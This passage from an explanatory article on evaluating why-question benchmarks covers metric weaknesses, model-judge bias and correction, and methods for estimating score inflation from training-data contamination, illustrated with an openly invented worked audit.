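| As a British citizen, she can enter her own country | 2 | 0.18 | Yes, another valid cause |
| She is a French citizen and the French do not need a visa | 10 | 0.80 | No |

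The wrong answer scores far higher than two of the correct ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) describes a pass mark of 0.3 as standard. At that mark, the auditor would accept the first and last answers and reject the other two. Adding a second reference, "She is also a British citizen", would raise the third answer to 0.38 but leave the reworded answer at 0.10.

Correct answers often get low scores. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), a study of questions about stories, two correct reference answers to the same question had an average ROUGE-L of 0.20. *The Illusion of Progress* compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 200 answers. Agreement was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for a model judge, though the researchers had deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed.

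*CUS-QA* (2025) found the opposite when comparing whole systems on factual questions, where word-overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness. It attributes this to many of the answers being names, which are hard to reword. That applies less to why-questions, whose answers are usually clauses.

### WikiWhy's sentence matching

Ho and colleagues designed their own scores for rationales. They split the model's rationale and the reference into sentences, then used BERTScore with the language model DeBERTa to compare every sentence in one with every sentence in the other. A pair counted as a match if its similarity passed 0.64. Precision is the share of the model's sentences that match a reference sentence, and recall is the share of reference sentences that match one of the model's. They added up the counts over the whole test set before calculating F1.

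This unordered version suits sets of statements. An ordered version for chains of statements counts only the longest series of matches in the reference's order. The reference rationale about Don Felder's doubts has three statements. If a model gave the third, about listeners' patience, and then the second, about the song's length, its unordered precision would be 2/2 and its recall 2/3, for an F1 of 0.80. The ordered version would count only one match, and F1 would fall to 0.40, although the explanation makes sense in either order.

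To test these scores, Ho and colleagues had three undergraduates judge whether each explanation was similar to the reference and whether it was correct. They take the close correlation between the two judgements (*r* = 0.82) as support for comparing explanations with their references. But the same people made both judgements, so one may have influenced the other.

The automatic score did much worse. The correlation between ordered F1 and human ratings of similarity was only 0.35, so F1 accounted for about 12% of the variation in those ratings. Even 0.35 may be an overestimate, because the researchers also used correlations with the ratings to choose the similarity measure and threshold. They don't report how well F1 predicted correctness. If F1 predicted correctness only through similarity, the correlation would be about 0.29 (0.35 × 0.82).

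The published results show that automatic metrics can be misleading. GPT-2 had an unordered F1 of 0.220 when given the true cause, and judges accepted 10% of its explanations. GPT-3 scored only 0.094 from the question alone, but judges accepted 14%. The tasks differ, and GPT-2's training on the workers' rationales probably helped it imitate their style. Giving GPT-3 an answer extracted from Wikipedia nearly tripled the number of its explanations that judges accepted, but raised its ROUGE-L only from 0.144 to 0.149.

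### Similarity and correctness in CommonWhy

Toroghi and colleagues found a similar mismatch with newer models. These are the results for the half of CommonWhy about lesser-known entities, taking each answer's best match among the references:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.277 | 0.172 | 0.072 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.476 | 0.412 | 0.424 |
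| ROUGE-L | 0.318 | 0.258 | 0.223 |
| Judged correct | 43.8% | 67.9% | 57.1% |

Gemini had the highest similarity scores of the systems tested, but o3 and GPT-5.1 gave more correct answers. Answer length may explain part of this. GPT-5.1 was far behind Gemini on precision but only slightly behind on recall, which would happen if it wrote longer answers with details missing from the references.

Toroghi and colleagues conclude that measuring correctness requires model judges, but their judge was GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as o3 and GPT-5.1, and they don't report checking its verdicts against people's. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, even after controlling for quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in most of its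 judges. Hiding the models' names may not help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges still ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did.

The bias may be weaker when a judge has a reference to check against. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little bias in judgements of short answers extracted from a text. Even a substantial bias would probably not overturn o3's lead. If GPT-4o had wrongly accepted a fifth of o3's incorrect answers and none of Gemini's, o3's true score would be about 60%, still well above Gemini's. The same assumption would cut GPT-5.1's lead to under three points.

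### Correct answers with false statements

An answer can give a correct cause and still include a false statement, because a judge looking for a match with the reference may ignore everything else. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, offer a way to check the rest. They divide a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compare each one with a trusted source:

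FActScore = (atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the text)

Suppose a model is asked why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah and answers, "An was born in 2003. Choi became president in 1979 and served for five years. Nobody can vote before being born." The cause is correct, but Choi served for less than a year. Wikipedia supports the two dates, contradicts the length of his term and may never state the rule about voting. If it doesn't, Wikipedia would support two of the four claims, for a score of 50%.

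Toroghi and colleagues calculated FActScore only for answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, checking facts against Wikidata and then Wikipedia. They describe all the models' scores as modest, and scores were lower for lesser-known entities. They take this as evidence that even correct answers often contain invented facts.

Some of the unsupported statements may still be true. Min and colleagues developed the measure for biographies, whose facts are usually easy to look up. CommonWhy also requires common-sense rules that are unlikely to appear in an encyclopedia, so a model that spells out its reasoning could lose marks for stating the rule about voting. Each model's score also covers a different set of questions, because the models answered different questions correctly.

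FActScore can't distinguish recall from inference either. Min and colleagues note that a system copying from the correct Wikipedia page should get a perfect score. The measure also doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer with a single true but irrelevant fact would score 100%. It works best as an accuracy check alongside a separate judgement of whether the answer gives the cause.

### Separate marks for the cause and the rationale

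GPT-3 often failed WikiWhy's explanation task by restating the question. When asked why A leads to B, it might write only "B because A". Ho and colleagues suggested that it had memorised the fact, but this is doubtful because the prompt already included both A and B.

They also argue that GPT-3 had not misunderstood the task, because the examples they picked by hand for the prompt contained no such mistakes. But one example, about the cost of producing aluminium, ends by saying that the price changed because technology improved the process, which mostly repeats the stated cause and effect.

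An auditor can handle restatements by marking the cause and the rationale separately. These invented responses answer the question of why Stephen Chbosky turned down *The Fault in Our Stars*:

| Response | Cause | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| He turned it down because it was too similar to *Perks*. | 1 | 0 |
| It was too similar to *Perks*, and making two such films might have typecast him as a director. | 1 | 1 |
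| He was busy with another film and had no time for this one. | 0 | 0 |

The first response gets credit only for the cause, which a model could have recalled from Wikipedia. The response would get no credit if the prompt had supplied the cause, as in the explanation-only task. The third response is coherent but starts from the wrong cause, so the auditor could record it as a plausible explanation without giving it credit.

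A rationale should pass two tests: it must support the answer and add something new. *RORA* (2024) includes instructions that ask human raters about each separately. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turn the same idea into a measure. They call a statement that merely combines the question and answer a vacuous rationale, and train two models to predict the answer. One sees only the vacuous rationale, *b*, and the other also sees the rationale being tested, *r*:

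REV = log *p*(answer | *r*, *b*) − log *p*(answer | *b*)

If the rationale raises the answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, REV is about 0.41 with natural logarithms. A restatement should score about zero, because it adds nothing to *b*. In tests on common-sense questions, two older measures gave vacuous rationales quite high scores, while REV gave them low ones. REV can also be positive when a rationale supports a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues recommend using it alongside accuracy. REV doesn't show whether the new information is true or whether the model memorised it.

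### Where model judges go wrong

Model judges are usually better than word overlap, but their mistakes can still favour copied answers. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two model judges with native speakers on riddles in dozens of languages. Overall, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the reference and about 5% of other correct answers.

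Errors like these could look like recall. Suppose two models each give a valid cause for 60% of why-questions. The first model's valid causes always match the reference, while the second's are always valid alternatives. With the error rates above, the judge would accept 57% of the first model's answers but only 43–45% of the second's, although the models are equally accurate.

Adding a second judge may not solve the problem, since the two judges in the riddle study shared about two-thirds of their errors. Both judges were also unusually lenient towards the strongest models. But in *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, one judge mostly underrated answers and another mostly overrated them.

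Judges given only a reference answer tend to be too strict. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found 66 wrongly rejected answers and 5 wrongly accepted ones among 624, mostly because the references were incomplete. Their method accepts answers that match the reference and checks the rest against facts retrieved using only the question. On new data, the average of its two error rates was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best existing method. For why-questions, however, checking against a retrieved Wikipedia passage could still favour the cause stated there over one the model inferred.

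Altered questions create another problem, because the judge may have memorized the original answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked judges to follow the new references. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were random, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when they were plausible. GPT-5 stayed above 95% on all four datasets.

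In the altered evacuation question, for example, a judge might recall Typhoon Bolaven and reject "a chlorine leak" even though it matches the reference. The auditor would then attribute the judge's error to the tested model.

### Checking a judge against people

To correct for a judge's errors, the auditor needs its sensitivity, *q*₁, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, *q*₀, which is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. People label a sample of answers, and the auditor compares their labels with the judge's. If the judge accepts a share *p* of all answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the true accuracy as:

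θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, provides real figures:

| | People said correct | People said incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge said correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge said incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People accepted 72.0% of the answers, while the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge accepted 85% of the answers that people accepted (sensitivity, 61.2 ÷ 72.0) and rejected 97% of those that people rejected (specificity, 27.1 ÷ 28.0). If the same judge accepted 50% of another model's answers, the corrected estimate would be about 57%.

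That estimate assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against taking this for granted, and the judges in the riddle study were lenient towards strong models. An auditor of WikiWhy should also measure the judge's sensitivity separately for copied answers, reworded answers and alternative causes, because a single average correction could leave the advantage for copied wording in place.

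A fairly small number of labels can be enough. In one example with a very large test set, Lee, Zeng and colleagues needed about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Separate estimates for each type of answer would require more labels.

Human raters who only check whether an answer matches the reference can also reject correct answers that the reference omits. Feng and colleagues avoided this by showing two annotators only the question and the answer and having them look up the facts independently, with a third annotator settling disagreements. They estimated that about 30% of the answers that the dataset's original, reference-based labels marked wrong were factually correct.

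## Estimating how much recall adds to a score

An auditor who has labelled the questions and marked the model's answers can estimate inflation by comparing the score with what the model would earn without recall. The usual substitute for that unobservable score is the model's accuracy on comparable questions whose answers the source doesn't state:

inflation = *A* − (*k* × *e* + *m* × *u*) ÷ (*k* + *m*)

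The model's overall accuracy is *A*. Of the questions, *k* are copyable, meaning they can be answered verbatim, and *m* are not. The model's accuracy on the *m* others is *u*. We don't know *e*, the accuracy the model would have on copyable questions without recall. The simplest assumption is that *e* equals *u*, in which case the formula for how much recall adds to the score reduces to *A* − *u*.

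### A worked audit

The results below are invented, since nobody seems to have published such an audit of WikiWhy. In the audit, the model answers 1,005 questions closed-book, the same number as in WikiWhy's test set.

| Correct answers | Copyable | Not copyable |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known entities | 492 of 600 (82%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Long-tail entities | 68 of 100 (68%) | 108 of 205 (53%) |
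| All questions | 560 of 700 (80%) | 183 of 305 (60%) |

The overall score is 743 out of 1,005, or 73.9%. Subtracting the 60% accuracy on questions that can't be copied gives a simple estimate of 13.9 points. Its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × (700 ÷ 1,005) × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 700 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 305) ≈ 4.4 points

The interval runs from about 9.5 to 18.3 points. This is probably weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because 86% of the copyable questions are about well-known entities, compared with 33% of the others. A model has more background information about famous people and places, so it would probably score higher on the copyable questions even if their answers weren't in its training data.

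A matched comparison sets each copyable question against others about equally well-known things. The model would be expected to get 450 of the 600 well-known copyable questions right (75%) and about 53 of the 100 long-tail ones (53%). It got 560 of the 700 right, about 57 more than expected. Dividing 57 by 1,005 gives an estimate of 5.7 points, so the mix of entities accounts for the other 8.2.

The matched estimate is also less certain. Its margin of error is about 5.5 points (an interval from 0.2 to 11.2) because only 100 questions involve well-known entities and lack a copyable answer. Adding 300 such questions would cut the margin to about 3.3 points if accuracy stayed the same.

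### What else has to match

The groups can differ in ways other than fame. Copyable answers restate one sentence, while some of the others combine several facts, so the copyable questions may also be easier to answer by inference. If this made them five points easier, the estimate would fall from 5.7 to 2.2 points. The estimate will be too low if the model also recalls answers in the comparison group, which can happen when another web page states a reason that Wikipedia doesn't.

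GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems written as a counterpart to the older GSM8K, is an example of closer matching. According to *Excess Separability*, the GSM1k writers matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. The paper also proposes a demanding standard under which someone who sees only an item's text should do no better than chance at telling which set it came from. An auditor could apply this to why-questions by hiding the answers and asking reviewers to guess which questions are copyable. If reviewers do better than chance, the groups differ in some visible way that may also affect difficulty.

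Human solve rates are harder to use for questions about particular films or rivers, because most people will not know the answer. It may work better to show people the question and its answer and ask how easily someone with general knowledge could have guessed it. The reason for Don Felder's doubts about "Hotel California" would score high, and Stephen Chbosky's reason for turning down a film would score lower. Another language model's accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty, because that model was probably trained on Wikipedia too, and its score would also include the recall that the auditor is trying to isolate.

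With several features to match, dividing the questions into groups soon leaves too few in each. A regression can use all the questions at once:

log-odds of a correct answer = α + β₁ × copyable + β₂ × fame + β₃ × guessability

The auditor fits this regression to the results, sets "copyable" to zero for every question, and uses the predicted accuracies as *e*. A study by NIST, the US standards agency, tested a related family of models, generalised linear mixed models, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In many cases the mixed models measured the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current techniques. But a regression can adjust only for recorded features, so it doesn't solve the problem of unknown differences.

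### Choosing a measure by its effect on scores

The simple estimate is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items marked clean. OpenAI's researchers compared these two scores for GPT-3 in 2020. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) centred their method on the difference, which they call estimated performance gain.

Their main idea was to use this gain to decide what should count as contaminated. Developers' matching rules varied widely, and the developers often reported that contamination hardly mattered. Singh and colleagues compared four such rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Each rule gives an item a contamination score from 0 to 1. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold with the highest value of:

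*z* = estimated gain ÷ (σ ÷ √*N*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark and *N* is the number of clean items. A rule that counted only the longest matching passage worked best overall, detecting a significant gain in 54 model-and-benchmark pairs. The largest Llama model's estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

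The effect of contamination varied by benchmark and model size. Up to about half the items in COPA, the test of everyday causes, overlapped with training text, but the overlap produced no measurable gain. Larger models often gained more from contamination than smaller ones. On TriviaQA, however, smaller models gained more, perhaps because the larger models already did well on the clean items, so recall could add less to their scores.

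Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a search for large gains can favour rules that flag easy items. In the invented audit, the simple estimate has a *z* of about 5.5, which would be highly significant under their test, although most of the gain comes from the mix of entities. Picking the highest *z* from many thresholds also tends to select favourable chance variation. Because the method counts contamination with no measurable effect as a false alarm, it can't establish that real contamination was harmless.

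### Testing the correction against a known answer

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, could check such estimates directly. They used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same text, except that one model in each pair had also seen test questions. The other supplied the score to recover. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 questions from MMLU, with 30% of them contaminated, and measured the typical error of each correction in percentage points:

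| Correction | Random items, seen once | Random items, seen often | Easy items, seen often | Hard items, seen often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Threshold with the largest gain | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Memory and difficulty combined | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The second row adapts the rule from Singh and colleagues to a memory test. The correction worked well when the heavily repeated items were a random sample, but when they were easy items, it increased the error from half a point to almost 15 points, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. An auditor of WikiWhy risks the same mistake if the copyable questions are mainly about famous subjects.

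The third row estimates the clean score as:

(1 ÷ *n*) × Σ [*p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × *y*ᵢ]

For each question, *p*ᵢ is the probability that training exposed the model to it, *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without that exposure, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The matched comparison is the special case where *p*ᵢ is 1 for copyable questions and 0 for the rest, and *q*ᵢ comes from the matching group. It gives a clean score of 68.2%, 5.7 points below 73.9%.

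A memory test could supply a more realistic *p* for each question, but a weak test can make the estimate worse. If the test couldn't distinguish between copyable questions and so gave each one a *p* of 0.5, the correction would halve to 2.9 points, even if recall caused the whole excess.

Wei and colleagues want developers to "spike" their training data with some test items at known rates and use those items to calibrate memory tests. Ten examples were enough to calibrate a simple test. Calibrating it on Wikipedia passages also worked for other benchmarks. For heavily repeated MMLU questions, this reduced the error from 13.1 points to 5.5, while calibrating on MMLU itself reduced it to 4.7. Items inserted only once were almost undetectable, but they also did little to raise the score.

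These experiments used exact copies of test questions, so the error rates may not apply to encyclopedia sentences. A developer could test this more directly by choosing half of WikiWhy's questions at random and excluding their source articles from the training data. Random selection would make the two halves comparable without matching, although the model might still learn some of the answers from other websites.

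### When the signs disagree

A model may fail every memory test on the source passage of a copyable question. Those tests miss much of what a model remembers, so the auditor should keep the question in the copyable group and check which passages the extra correct answers come from. If most of the 57 extra answers in the invented audit came from passages the model seems to remember, recall would be a plausible explanation. If the excess were just as large for the other passages, the memory test might be too weak, or the copyable questions might be easier for an unrelated reason.

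The opposite conflict occurs when a model remembers a passage but still answers correctly after someone rewords the question. The correct answer does not show that the model reasoned its way there, because training on a question can also help a model answer rewordings of it. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 100 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and compared the results with those on 100 problems they had left out. Averaged over four training runs per model, this leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen.

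A test that compares the two versions would detect only the 6-point difference and miss the other 76% of the gain (95% interval 50% to 113%). For one model, the test would miss the leak entirely, because accuracy rose more on the reworded versions than on the originals.

Training one model on multiple-choice science questions from ARC, with their correct answers, raised its accuracy by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on versions with a reworded question but the same options. Rewording the options too reduced the gain to 24 points. These were small models trained intensively on leaked items, so the figures may not apply to a large model trained on Wikipedia. But the problem extends to why-questions, because rewording the question about Chbosky doesn't change the reason he gave.

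A model can also be familiar with a question without answering it more accurately. In the same study, Phi-3-mini was slightly more confident on the original ARC questions than on the reworded ones, but no more accurate. With ten comparisons, the difference in confidence could be due to chance. Averaging such signs into one contamination score would hide the fact that they conflict. It is better to estimate inflation from accuracy, use memory tests to judge whether recall explains it, and treat success on reworded questions as weak evidence against recall.

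Success after someone changes the facts is stronger evidence of reasoning, but only for questions that come with a passage.

### When the training data are secret

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found adequate public information on overlap for only 9 of 30 models. They want developers to publish either their training data or overlap statistics for every public benchmark they report results on. For WikiWhy, a useful statistic would cover the source passages as well as the questions.

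Without such information, an auditor can still report the share of copyable questions, the accuracy in each matched group, and the simple and matched estimates with their intervals. The auditor should state that the analysis assumes the source articles were in the training data, and give the error rates of any memory test. The auditor should also call the result possible inflation, since the comparison alone isn't enough to establish that recall is the cause.

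Opoku and Banahene offer a way to express part of this uncertainty as a range. They compare accuracy on public questions and fresh rewordings, then do the same for a control set that has never been public. The control shows how much rewording changes scores when the model can't have seen the originals. If the public gap lies between *L* and *U*, and the control gap between *L*′ and *U*′, the range for the advantage from exposure is:

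*L* − *U*′ − ρ to *U* − *L*′ + ρ

The auditor chooses ρ in advance to allow for differences between the benchmark and the control set. If the public gap is between 0 and 8 points, the control gap is between −3 and 5, and ρ is 2, the advantage could be anywhere from −7 to 13 points. This range covers only the advantage tied to the original wording, which may be a small part of what the model gained.

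Their audit of five open models on GSM8K and ARC found no clear advantage on public questions over control questions. But with 200 public questions and 40 to 60 control questions, their full rule for claiming contamination would have detected a 10-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time. A null result from an audit of this size is therefore weak evidence against contamination.

Another recent method doesn't yet support an estimate of how much recall inflates scores. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, had copies of a model delete details from 100 questions, reword the questions and add irrelevant material. Another copy then answered using only these damaged versions. With eight damaged versions of each question, 10 of 12 models scored higher than they did with one faithful version, which the researchers attribute to reactivated memories.

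But several versions may together restore what each one lost, and processing the question repeatedly may help a model solve it. A fairer control would use eight faithful versions and a benchmark that the models could not have seen. The sample is also small, and about a quarter of each model's answers changed between conditions, which implies a margin of error of nearly 10 points for any one model.

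Secret data matter less if the goal is only to rank models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed results from 47 public models on four benchmarks. Rankings on original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Rewording can't remove all recall, but rankings on newly written questions were also similar, with a correlation of 0.972.

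If every model has learned the same Wikipedia sentences about equally well, recall may raise all their WikiWhy scores without changing their ranking much. This is less certain when the models differ greatly in size, since larger models often memorize more.

NIST (2026) has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. Keeping a why-question benchmark private in this way would protect its questions and labels from leaks, but models could still recall the Wikipedia text it is based on.

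### When recall is part of what the benchmark tests

All these estimates assume that recalled answers shouldn't count, but whether they should depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Someone who has read why Chbosky turned down the film knows the reason, and should get the point in a cinema quiz. If WikiWhy claimed only to test knowledge of causes, 73.9% would be a fair score for the model in the invented audit, and the 5.7 points would describe how it got part of that score.

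Singh and colleagues similarly would count a verbatim copy of a test question as contamination but probably not other text that conveys the same fact, because a model has to learn facts from somewhere. Song and colleagues also accept that retrieving correct answers is a real and useful ability.

Even a knowledge test has to exclude leaked questions, because its items are a sample of a larger body of knowledge. A model that trains on all of Wikipedia is about as likely to learn the causes in the test as thousands of others like them, so its score still indicates how much it knows. Training on the 1,005 test items would raise the score without teaching the model much about anything else.

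The objection is weaker when the benchmark is presented as a test of reasoning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends defining precisely what an evaluation measures and measuring its components separately. For why-questions, that would mean reporting separate scores for accuracy on copyable questions, accuracy on other questions, and rationales.

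A single correct answer in the source's own wording also isn't enough to show that a model knows a fact, because the model can recall the fact under one name and miss it under another.
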